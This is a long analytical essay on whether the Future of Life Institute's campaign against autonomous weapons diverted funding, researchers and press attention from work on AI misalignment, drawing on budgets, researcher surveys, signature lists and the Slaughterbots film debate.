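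The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $2.99 million in 2018, 75% of it on research, according to its *2018 Making a Difference Annual Report*. The next largest category took 12%, so outreach cost at most $360,000. This time FLI named two main uses for the outreach money: its website, and support for scientists and industry leaders who were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Weapons work may therefore have taken a larger share of a smaller budget. FLI also helped organise a two-day meeting in Pretoria for 29 delegates from 20 African countries, but it was partly about the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

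The 2018 grant round gives some idea of what the money could have bought instead. FLI received applications from 181 teams asking for $47 million, and gave $2 million to ten projects on the safety of AGI, an average of $200,000 each. At that average, the money spent on outreach in 2018 would have paid for at most one or two more projects, and the 2017 outreach budget for two or three. That would have been a real gain for a small field if the best rejected proposals were any good. But to free up all that money, FLI would have had to give up its website and podcast as well as the weapons campaign.

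FLI's total spending then fell to $1.28 million in 2019 and $470,000 in 2020, the year Aguirre published his essay on autonomous weapons.

| Year | Total spending | Research or grants | Most that weapons work could have cost | What that limit includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.95 million | $1.19 million | $0.51 million | All outreach and education |
| 2018 | $2.99 million | $2.24 million | $0.36 million | The largest category after research |
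| 2020 | $0.47 million | Not broken down | $0.47 million | Everything |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.9 million | $5.4 million | All policy, education and outreach |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $7.3 million | $8.6 million | All programmes except grants |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | $17.6 million | All programmes except grants |

The limits for the later years are much higher because FLI grew and its published categories became broader, so they are not evidence that weapons work grew at the same rate.

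### After the Buterin gift

FLI received $670.5 million in contributions in 2021, nearly all of it from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI recorded losses of about $214 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022, but the remaining money was about 40 times its total spending from 2015 to 2020.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported expenses of $379 million in its filing for 2022. Most of this was probably a transfer to related organisations. One of them, the Lightcone Foundation, gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025, over 99% of FLI's revenue that year, according to FLI's *Financial Statements, December 31, 2025*. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, sits on Lightcone's board. FLI's *Finances* page describes the money that covers its costs as funds functioning as an endowment.

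The gift had no conditions, so any of it that FLI spent on weapons could have gone to misalignment instead. But with hundreds of millions in reserve, FLI didn't have to cancel a safety grant to pay for a trip to Geneva. Before 2021 it might have had to, which makes the diversion claim more plausible for those years.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Annual Report 2023* lists 16 grants worth about $8.6 million. The largest were $1.86 million to FAR AI, which does safety research, and $1.4 million to a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. None went to a weapons campaign. The report describes FLI's own weapons work under policy, a category that cost $2.16 million and also included lobbying on the European Union's AI Act and preparing for the Bletchley summit.

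One of the 21 staff members on FLI's 2023 list, Anna Hehir, had autonomous weapons in the job title. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements, December 31, 2024 and 2023* list $6.1 million in programme costs other than grants for 2023, or about $290,000 for each person on the staff list. If Hehir's programme cost about that much, FLI spent roughly $0.3 million on autonomous weapons work, around 3% of what it gave away in grants. This estimate leaves out colleagues who helped, for example with the Costa Rica conference, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Even then, weapons work would have been a small part of FLI's budget.

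By 2025, FLI's accounts are almost no use for setting an upper limit on its spending on autonomous weapons work. FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, three times as much as the year before, and $5.0 million on payroll, but neither figure is a proper limit because a diplomatic campaign also needs travel, events and legal advice. The only safe limit is the $17.6 million that FLI spent on all programmes except grants. Even that assumes that no grants went to weapons work, which can't be checked in the audited accounts because they don't name the recipients. Much of the extra marketing money may have gone to the statement on superintelligence that FLI published that year.

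### Money in the wider campaign

Stop Killer Robots has a small budget for a coalition of 301 organisations. It began operating as an independent Swiss association in August 2025, and in the five months to December it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 480,000, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. At that rate it would spend about 1.2 million francs a year, or roughly $1.4 million, which is about what FLI gave to the Alignment Research Center team in 2023. The annual estimate is approximate because a Canadian member organisation had been handling the coalition's money and may still have paid some of its bills. It also excludes Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other members' own spending.

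In the year to March 2025, Stop Killer Robots received most of its money through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation and some from a private Japanese donor called United Peace International. It gave its members $232,280 in small grants. The coalition doesn't name FLI as a donor or identify the people who gave through the Swiss foundation, so nobody can be sure what else they would have supported. But donors to a humanitarian disarmament campaign would probably have chosen another humanitarian or peace group before a lab studying AI misalignment.

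Founders Pledge calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare under-funded, but the summary of its report doesn't estimate total funding. Ruhl says that "killer robots" attract more money than the strategic risks Founders Pledge recommends working on. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* reports that the organization has since committed $1.86 million to a university security lab. That is more than Stop Killer Robots would spend in a year at its 2025 rate.

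AI safety now receives much more money than the coalition. *A better statement on AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of $100 million to $200 million a year worldwide. The estimate is second-hand and imprecise, but it suggests that moving the coalition's whole central budget to AI safety would increase the field's funding by only about 1%.

The comparison for 2017 is harder to make. FLI's $1.19 million for research is a minimum for the whole field, because Open Philanthropy and others also funded safety work. The field was far smaller than today, so an extra few hundred thousand dollars would have mattered more. If the campaign did take a noticeable amount of money from misalignment research, it was probably in those early years.

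### What donors would otherwise have funded

The best evidence for the diversion claim is FLI's donor list. FLI received 160 donations in 2017, but only four donors gave $100,000 or more. Besides Musk, it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Jaan Tallinn and a few others. Several of them were already supporting work on existential risk. If FLI hadn't existed, some of their money would probably have gone to work on misalignment through another organisation. The Swiss and Japanese money behind Stop Killer Robots is much less likely to have gone to such work.

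But these donors knew what they were paying for. Tallinn has been on FLI's board since the beginning and had signed the 2015 letter. FLI thanked Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley group and Tallinn again for 2018, after *Slaughterbots* had made the weapons campaign famous. They may have liked the campaign, or tolerated it for the sake of FLI's other work. Either way, they could have objected by giving elsewhere. Musk's donation is different because FLI said it funded the safety grants, and cancelling the weapons campaign wouldn't have made it any larger.

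The yearly totals show no sign that publicity about weapons attracted new donors, which might have increased the money for misalignment. Contributions were $2.3 million in 2017, $2.7 million in 2018 and $2.4 million in 2019, then fell to $0.5 million in 2020. A film that tens of millions of people watched did not produce a lasting rise in donations. These totals are a crude test, though, since a single payment from Musk could hide a change in everyone else's giving.

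In 2025, donors other than the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI a total of $36,821. FLI says it did little fundraising that year, but its publicity about weapons and superintelligence did not bring in much money by itself.

Buterin's gift is so large that it could reverse the calculation. FLI spent $11.1 million from 2015 to 2020. If 26% of that went to weapons, which is probably too high, the campaign cost $2.9 million. That is 0.6% of the roughly $457 million that was left of the 2021 contributions after losses on asset sales. The campaign therefore brought in more money than it cost, on average, if its fame raised the chance of the gift by more than 0.6 percentage points. Lowering the chance by the same amount would have doubled the campaign's cost.

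There is no good evidence either way. The fellowship programme that FLI named after Buterin is for research on AI existential safety, which suggests an interest in the larger risks but doesn't explain how he came to trust FLI with so much money. Someone who first heard of FLI through *Slaughterbots* might have gone on to read about AGI, but so might someone who had read Tegmark's book or heard about the Asilomar conference.

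### The time of senior people

None of these figures includes the time that the people who ran FLI spent on autonomous weapons. FLI's tax filings show no pay for Tegmark, Aguirre or any other officer through 2020. They also show no other salaries, although FLI had a core team of six in 2017, whom it may have paid as contractors.

In 2022 FLI paid Tegmark $466,000 and Aguirre $391,000. If each had spent a tenth of the year on autonomous weapons, their combined time would have been worth roughly $86,000 at those later rates. That adds modestly to the 2017 estimate, but salary may be a poor measure of what they could have done about misalignment instead.

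The value of Stuart Russell's time is even harder to estimate. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots* and presented it at the UN while leading one of the research groups that FLI was funding to work on AI safety. The group kept publishing, and FLI's list for 2017 includes *The off-switch game*, a paper about whether a machine has reason to let people turn it off. So the campaign may have slowed Russell's safety research, but it didn't stop it. His time was harder to replace than a few hundred thousand dollars of FLI's outreach money, which another donor could have provided, because very few people in 2017 could have taken his place.

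## Whether the issue brought researchers to AI safety

If the campaign took time that Stuart Russell could have spent on misalignment, it may have made up for this by bringing other researchers into AI safety. Someone who joined the field because of autonomous weapons and stayed for ten years would be worth several of FLI's safety grants. But showing that the campaign recruited researchers requires examples of people who cared about the weapons first and came to misalignment because of them, not just people who care about both.

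### What AI researchers believed

In the 2017 Asilomar poll that Aguirre cited, the principle against an arms race in autonomous weapons came first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the institute drafted a list of principles, small groups at the conference rewrote them, and all the participants then said which versions they supported. Each of the 23 principles that survived had the support of at least 90% of participants. The most popular principle can therefore have beaten the least popular by at most ten percentage points, so its first place is weak evidence that the researchers thought weapons especially important.

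The sample is a bigger problem, because FLI had organised the conference for 146 participants straight after a workshop for the teams it was paying to study AI safety. The poll shows that people already interested in AI safety disliked autonomous weapons. To support the recruitment claim, it would have to show that concern about autonomous weapons led people to AI safety.

Not everyone who signed the principles accepted the wider agenda. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed them but was bothered by the one that warns against assuming limits on future AI, because he thought it implied that superintelligence was an immediate danger. He called this "a distraction" from nearer problems. He was much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so on its own.

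Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) had a better sample in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2019 they wrote to 3,030 people who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 of them (17%) answered at least some questions. Each respondent gave an opinion on two of three kinds of military work. Among those asked about autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for logistics. 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their own employer took up work on autonomous weapons. This group made up 42% of those who opposed such work, which implies that about 74% opposed it at least somewhat.

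In the same survey, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority than it did. The two groups would overlap heavily even if their views were unrelated. If 74% of a group hold one view and 68% hold another, at least 42% must hold both, and about 50% will if the views are independent. So the fact that many researchers oppose autonomous weapons and also support safety research is almost no evidence about whether one view led to the other.

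Zhang and colleagues also defined AI safety broadly enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, so someone who worried only about self-driving cars could support it. Asked about 13 problems that companies and governments might need to manage, the machine learning researchers they surveyed rated value alignment, the closest item to misalignment, as less important than the American public did. Almost every item scored around 2.5 out of 3, so this was a difference of degree. Still, if opposing autonomous weapons naturally led people to worry about misalignment, one would expect machine learning researchers to have rated value alignment as more important than the public did by 2019.

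AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked AI researchers about safety in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Want more priority for AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 17% | 68% |
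| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (1,329 for this question) | 15% | 70% |

The 21-point rise between 2016 and 2019 came while the weapons campaign was most visible, with *Slaughterbots* in 2017 and the pledge in 2018. This fits the recruitment claim, but the Asilomar conference, new university centres for AI safety and public arguments about biased algorithms date from the same years. The first survey came a year after the 2015 letter, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the letter changed anything.

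Part of the rise may come from a change in wording, as Zhang and colleagues warned that they had changed the definition of AI safety since 2016. Grace and colleagues later added research on bias to the examples for some respondents and found no significant difference in the answers. This makes it a little less likely that wording explains the whole rise, though the 2019 change was larger.

The flat line after 2019 is hard to interpret because each survey asked whether safety should have more priority than it had at the time. The field was growing, so giving the same answer in 2023 as in 2019 implies that researchers wanted more safety research in absolute terms. It is still striking that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two famous open letters barely changed the percentage, perhaps because most researchers who were willing to say yes had already done so.

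Researchers can also agree that misalignment matters and carry on with their own research, so their agreement is not enough to show that they were recruited to AI safety. In a 2023 survey, respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give you what you ask for and not what you want. 54% said that it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% called the problem harder or much harder than others in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

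*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least were the least worried about catastrophe. The causation could run either way, since worried people read more about safety. But if familiarity does make people worry, the 2015 letter was a poor way to recruit researchers, because it didn't mention misalignment.

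### What AI risk researchers believed

A survey of people already in the field gives a different picture. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett contacted 135 safety and governance researchers, including some at FLI, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and estimated how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Three scenarios were versions of misalignment, and the other two were a war that AI had made worse and deliberate misuse outside such a war.

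The median estimates for all five scenarios fell between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. So a typical AI risk researcher thought war was about as likely a cause as any single misalignment scenario, although the median total for the three misalignment scenarios was 50%. This is decent evidence that the agenda had broadened to include war by 2020. It is not much evidence about autonomous weapons, because the war scenario also covered nuclear and other weapons. Clarke and his co-authors called their results only "signposts", and respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

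The survey also found that 69% of respondents had, since their first year in the field, lowered their estimate for the classic scenario in which a single superintelligent system quickly takes over the world. Clarke and his co-authors thought this might be because respondents now expected other disasters to happen first. If so, many people entered the field worried about superintelligence and later came to take other dangers, perhaps including war, more seriously.

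More recently, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which respondents see each other's reasons and can revise their answers over several rounds. Of the experts, 26.8% put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns for the next five years, a larger share than for any other risk. Experts on that risk gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. The figure for misalignment was about 17%, a small difference given the first estimate's plausible range of 15% to 27.5%.

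The category is of limited use here because it combines autonomous weapons with malware and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counts as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The experts might have given the same answers if FLI had never campaigned against autonomous weapons.

### Who signed what

Signature lists at least show the order in which people made commitments. Four can be compared: the 2015 letter, FLI's March 2023 call for a pause in training the largest models, a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), and FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement by CAIS, a San Francisco non-profit, was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*Views on AI Existential Risk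 Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

| Signer | 2015 weapons letter | 2023 pause letter | 2023 CAIS statement | 2025 superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | No | No |

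Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Of the six people in the table, LeCun is the only one who signed the weapons letter but none of the later statements. The five who signed a later statement are weak evidence that the weapons letter recruited people to AI safety, because the number would be much the same if it had recruited nobody.

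The overlap between researchers who signed the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons and those who later warned about extinction does not show that the issue brought anyone to AI safety. Russell's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 4,667 AI researchers signed the letter, including almost the entire leadership of the field. Nearly all the leading researchers who later warned about extinction would therefore have signed it, and so would nearly all those who later dismissed the idea. Learning anything from the overlap would require comparing the signers with leading researchers who refused to sign, and there were too few of those.

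FLI's weapons letter also came too late to explain the early interest in AI safety. All six people in the table had signed FLI's letter on research priorities in January 2015, six months before the weapons letter. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), FLI had received roughly 300 applications for its first safety grants by the end of March. The prospect of money no doubt helped, but hundreds of researchers had come forward to work on AI safety before FLI asked anyone to oppose autonomous weapons.

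Signature counts give a rough upper limit on how many less famous signers the issue could have brought to AI safety. The weapons letter was signed by 2,981 AI and robotics researchers, and by the end of 2017, 1,273 AI researchers had signed the Asilomar Principles, which mention superintelligence. Even if all 1,273 had also signed the letter, more than half of the letter's researchers had not signed the principles. Some may not have seen the principles, and signing them did not prove concern about superintelligence, since Weld signed them too.

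The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signers to neither take part in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use of autonomous weapons. It has 5,218 signatures, about 15% of the number on the 2015 letter, which called on governments to act but required nothing more of its signers. If most of the letter's supporters didn't go as far as making a personal promise about weapons, few are likely to have changed their research because of the letter.

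The weapons letter appealed to researchers' interest in protecting their field's reputation, which also helps to explain why someone might sign it and reject the later letters. A researcher who wanted AI to advance quickly could sign it to avoid a public backlash, but would have good reason to refuse to sign a letter calling for a pause.

### What the researchers say moved them

Stuart Russell, who did more than anyone to connect the two issues, was concerned about human-level AI long before he worked on autonomous weapons. He told Quanta that the first edition of his textbook, in 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?", which he wrote because people in AI didn't seem to be thinking much about the consequences. His work on autonomous weapons began in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a new campaign. The email puzzled him, even though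 he sat on one of the organisation's local committees and had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. He replied that computer scientists might start with a professional rule against designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

So Russell was worried about human-level AI 19 years before he worked on weapons, though the weapons issue might still have pushed him from worrying to doing research. *AI and Uncertainty* traces his main idea about controllable AI to a ride on the Paris Metro in 2014, about a year after the email. But it credits the music he was listening to, Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, which made him think that AI should support human experiences like that one. The idea also has little to do with weapons. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they don't pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm.

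Russell treats autonomous weapons and misaligned AI as separate dangers. In Aventine's podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he described autonomous weapons as cheap weapons of mass destruction that people would use on purpose. He complained that the major powers kept talking as if the only danger was that the weapons might wake up and decide to take over the world. He discussed his worry about general AI later, with different examples, such as a machine that takes an order to get to the airport too literally. Someone he convinced about the weapons would still need a separate argument to start worrying about misalignment.

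Toby Walsh, who launched the 2015 letter with Russell, is a clearer example of someone who campaigned on weapons for their own sake. In 2017 he told FLI that he had become involved partly because the arms race was already happening. "It's actually stupid AI that they're going to be fielding," he said, meaning systems that can't tell soldiers from civilians and that terrorists could hack. His article *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, published the same year, questioned the idea that machines would inevitably improve themselves until they far surpassed people. Walsh's belief that weak AI could be very dangerous in the wrong hands gave him no particular reason to worry about AGI.

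Yoshua Bengio comes closest to fitting the recruitment claim, because he opposed autonomous weapons years before he became a leading voice on catastrophic AI risk. At Asilomar in 2017 he said that one of the greatest dangers was that people would "deal with AI in an irresponsible way or maliciously", and suggested that a more equal society would reduce that danger. That autumn he and Hinton joined other Canadian researchers in asking their prime minister to support a ban on autonomous weapons. He and Russell later served on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

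But Bengio gives another reason for the change. He has said he began to take the loss of human control seriously in early 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when he realised how soon it might happen and thought about the future of his children and grandson. By then he had publicly opposed autonomous weapons for more than seven years, which suggests that the weapons issue alone had not convinced him about misalignment.

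Geoffrey Hinton's concerns about military AI and AGI are even further apart. He left the United States for Canada in the 1980s partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money, and he has long opposed the use of AI on the battlefield. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. Hinton changed his mind because of what the new models could do, not because of his nearly four decades of unease about military AI or FLI's campaign.

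Yann LeCun signed the same 2015 letter against autonomous weapons as Hinton, but he drew the opposite conclusion from the same models. In October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would soon be smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0% and Hinton's at about 50%.

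None of these five accounts supports the recruitment claim, but they don't rule it out. All five men were famous before 2015 and would have heard about AI risk anyway, so the campaign had less chance to make a difference to them than to a graduate student. People also tend to remember a dramatic moment, such as trying ChatGPT, better than years of conversations at conferences. The campaign may have made it easier for Bengio to speak out in 2023, since he already knew FLI and had signed its letters. But he had also been to its safety conference at Asilomar, which could have had the same effect.

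### Weapons as a bridge to other concerns

Even if the campaign didn't change what researchers thought about AGI, it may have taught them to act together. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the best account of how this might work. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, looked at campaigns by AI researchers and technology workers from 2013 to 2019. He described these researchers and workers as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works and want the same policies. Nuclear strategists had formed such a community before the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Belfield called the 2013 launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots a key moment in forming the AI community.

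Belfield's best example of what the AI community could do is from April 2018, when 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university. One of its research centres was working with an arms company, and the researchers feared that the project involved autonomous weapons. KAIST soon made clear that it would not work on them. Belfield argued that AI researchers had this kind of power partly because they were scarce and hard to replace, which also helped the Google employees who protested against a Pentagon contract that year.

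This is a plausible benefit of the weapons campaign, and opinion surveys would miss it. But Belfield's evidence doesn't show that the campaign helped the catastrophic risk agenda. He treated autonomous weapons, ethics and safety, and employee organising as three examples of activism, and did not track whether individuals moved from one to another. He listed the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences under ethics and safety, and did not suggest that they depended on the weapons campaign. The 2015 letter came six months after the Puerto Rico conference, so the conference could hardly have depended on it.

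Belfield also thought that the community's success depended on a coherent shared culture, and he wasn't sure that this culture would last. It didn't last on catastrophic risk, and by the summer of 2023 Hinton and Bengio were warning about extinction while LeCun publicly dismissed the idea. Although the three had agreed about autonomous weapons for years, they did not share a view of AGI, and their disagreement about it was impolite.

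Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, made a more general case in a 2019 article, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They thought it was a mistake to divide the debate into one camp worried about present-day AI and another worried about the distant future, and they wanted more attention to the connections between these concerns. Autonomous weapons are a good example because they exist now but share some of AGI's problems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that discussions of existential risk should include AI systems much less powerful than AGI.

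These are good reasons for people who study catastrophic risk to pay attention to weapons, but weaker reasons to expect people who study weapons to start worrying about AGI. Weld and Walsh could accept everything about the dangers of present-day AI and still think superintelligence was unlikely or far away. To change their minds, someone would have to argue about how capable AI will become and how hard it will be to control. The weapons issue doesn't involve either subject, which is also why it was so easy for almost everyone to sign the letter.

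In the Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2017), Tegmark credited the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the research grants that followed with helping to make AI safety mainstream, and called Asilomar a milestone in doing the same for AGI safety. He wrote about the weapons letter and *Slaughterbots* separately, as attempts to stigmatise the weapons. This is FLI's judgement of its own work, and nobody outside it had checked how much the conference achieved. But FLI would have had good reason to claim that the weapons campaign was bringing researchers to AI safety, since donors like to hear that one project helps another, and the temptation must have been strongest that year, when *Slaughterbots* came out.

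Movement from AI safety to the weapons campaign is better documented than movement the other way. Russell, Hassabis, Horvitz and FLI's founders had all taken an interest in the safety of advanced AI before the 2015 letter. Prominent researchers probably came to the weapons campaign from the catastrophic risk agenda more often than they went the other way.

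## Effects on press coverage and public attention

AI researchers made up a tiny part of the campaign's audience. Tens of millions of people watched *Slaughterbots*, and many of them had probably never heard of misalignment. If the diversion claim is right about attention, the press and public gave autonomous weapons some of the interest they would otherwise have given to misaligned AI.

### The size of the audience

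The Future of Life Institute estimated that the film had about 60 million views across platforms by the end of 2017, and raised the estimate to 70 million a year later. The institute's material on superintelligence reached far fewer people.

| Item | Subject | Audience in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots*, all platforms | Weapons | About 60 million views |
| *Slaughterbots*, YouTube | Weapons | Over 2 million views |
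| FLI's website on autonomous weapons | Weapons | Over 200,000 visitors in six weeks |
| MinutePhysics video with Max Tegmark | Superintelligence | Over 700,000 views |
| Panel discussion at Asilomar | Superintelligence | Over 300,000 views |
| FLI's general page on AI | Benefits and risks of AI | Over 500,000 readers |
| FLI's online survey | Superintelligence | Over 50,000 people |

The 200-to-1 ratio between the film's 60 million views and the panel's 300,000 is based on different measures. The film's total covers every platform, including some that count a view after a few seconds, while the panel's covers only YouTube. Paul Scharre's CNAS article *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (22 December 2017) gives the film's YouTube views. By that count, the film had about 7 times as many views as the panel, but only about twice as many as the panel and the MinutePhysics video together.

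View counts also don't show what people would have watched instead. Someone who watched a seven-minute thriller about assassin drones probably wouldn't otherwise have watched a panel discussion on superintelligence. Readership of FLI's general page on AI rose to about 750,000 in 2018, the first full year after the film, whereas the diversion claim implies it should have fallen. However, some of those readers may have come from Tegmark's TED talk that year, which 1.2 million people watched.

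Press coverage is a better measure because newspapers have limited space. FLI counted about 550 articles worldwide that mentioned it in 2017, and about 100 articles about *Slaughterbots*. The film came out on 12 November, so it averaged roughly 14 articles a week for the rest of the year. If all of those articles mentioned FLI, its other work averaged about nine a week over the whole year. Autonomous weapons were therefore probably journalists' main interest in FLI for a short time.

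But superintelligence had drawn attention only three months earlier. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which is largely about it, came out in August 2017, became a *New York Times* bestseller and was reviewed in *Nature*, *Science* and the *Guardian*. FLI's own readers seem to have followed both subjects. The film's announcement was the second most read article on FLI's site that year, a piece about the Asilomar discussions was third, and one on aligning AI with human values was fifth.

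### The film and the argument about its realism

Stuart Russell wanted a film about autonomous weapons because explaining the danger in words wasn't working. When the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* asked him how the film came about (Crowder 2017), he described a meeting with a very senior US defence official. The official had asked experts about the danger, and assured Russell in all seriousness that the weapons would not seize power like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell concluded that if this man didn't understand what the campaigners meant, probably nobody else did.

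Russell wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and FLI paid for the film. It opens with the head of an arms company showing an audience a tiny drone that recognises faces and blows open a mannequin's skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and students in several countries. Russell appears at the end to warn that the technology already exists in basic form. The drones were all computer-generated, but many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales presentation was real.

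In the film *Slaughterbots*, people order all the killing and the drones do what their owners want, so a viewer could come away afraid of AI without learning anything about misalignment.

Scharre thought the film worked well as propaganda and failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions Scharre found in it:

- Governments will mass-produce lethal microdrones as weapons of mass destruction.
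- There is no effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

He called these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective countermeasures. He said the navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but he suspected it would be little use against a swarm.

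In January 2018 Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and their FLI colleague Ariel Conn published a reply. According to Turchin's summary, they argued that countries may have good reason to build large drone armies, that drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists could get enough of them for a coordinated attack.

Scharre replied again in February. According to the extract that CNAS (2018) published, he thought both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how people and institutions would react. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to a recent attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria, and predicted that armed groups would carry out larger and more autonomous attacks. He didn't expect such groups to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

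Russell's scenario has become more technically feasible since then. Choussat (2026) writes that most of the technology for a real slaughterbot exists, including fist-sized airframes and software that can track a human target. This does little to settle Russell's argument with Scharre, which was mostly about whether governments would build such drones to massacre civilians and then lose control of them.

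The exchange also bears on the credibility claim, because Scharre had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Someone with that background seemed especially likely to dismiss the Future of Life Institute (FLI) over a sensational film, yet in March 2020 he spent more than an hour on FLI's AI Alignment Podcast. Habryka, who disliked the viral videos, came from the AI safety community. The film may therefore have damaged FLI's reputation more among its allies than among defence experts, although two people are weak evidence for this.

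The podcast episode is also a small, clear example of attention going to weapons instead of alignment. The programme was about alignment, but Scharre's episode devoted about four minutes to whether regulating the weapons mattered for alignment, and most of the rest to the weapons themselves.

The Future of Life Institute repeated the method in 2021 with a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, which had over two million YouTube views within about eight days, faster than the original. The institute's *Special Newsletter Slaughterbots Sequel* (2021) asked viewers to sign an Amnesty International petition before the UN review conference in Geneva that December. At the conference, governments agreed only to keep talking. Public attention was evidently easier to get than a treaty, so even if the campaign took attention from misalignment, that attention would not necessarily have achieved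 more there.

### Whether journalists merged the two dangers

Coverage could also have harmed the catastrophic risk agenda by confusing people about it, even without taking attention away from it. FLI complained in 2015 that the press presented worries about superintelligence as fears of the *Terminator*. Russell (2022) made the same complaint about coverage of autonomous weapons. He thought pictures of rampaging robots led people to dismiss the weapons as science fiction, or to think the problem was that Skynet would become conscious and hate humans.

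In Russell's experience, confusion with popular ideas about runaway AI mostly hindered the weapons campaign, whereas the critics had feared the reverse. The defence official heard about autonomous weapons but responded as if the question were about AI takeover. At the UN in 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

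Russell also noticed that stills from *Slaughterbots* gradually began to replace *Terminator* pictures in articles about the weapons. If he is right, the film helped to separate the two subjects, since a small quadcopter looks nothing like a conscious, hostile machine. He didn't count the pictures, though, and he has an obvious reason to view his own film favorably.

Some newspapers conflated the danger of autonomous weapons with that of human extinction. The 2018 boycott of KAIST was about autonomous weapons, but a headline in the *Sun* said the South Korean university was "secretly developing killer AI robot army that could destroy humanity". Mind Matters quotes this headline and two similar ones, but it picked them because they were scary, so they can't show how common the mistake was.

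AI safety researchers sometimes encouraged the association between their field and autonomous weapons. Russell leads Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which studies alignment. CHAI announced the film as its own news in *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017) and was pleased with the "vast amount of media coverage". A reporter who came across the centre that way would reasonably have thought that alignment research was about armed drones.

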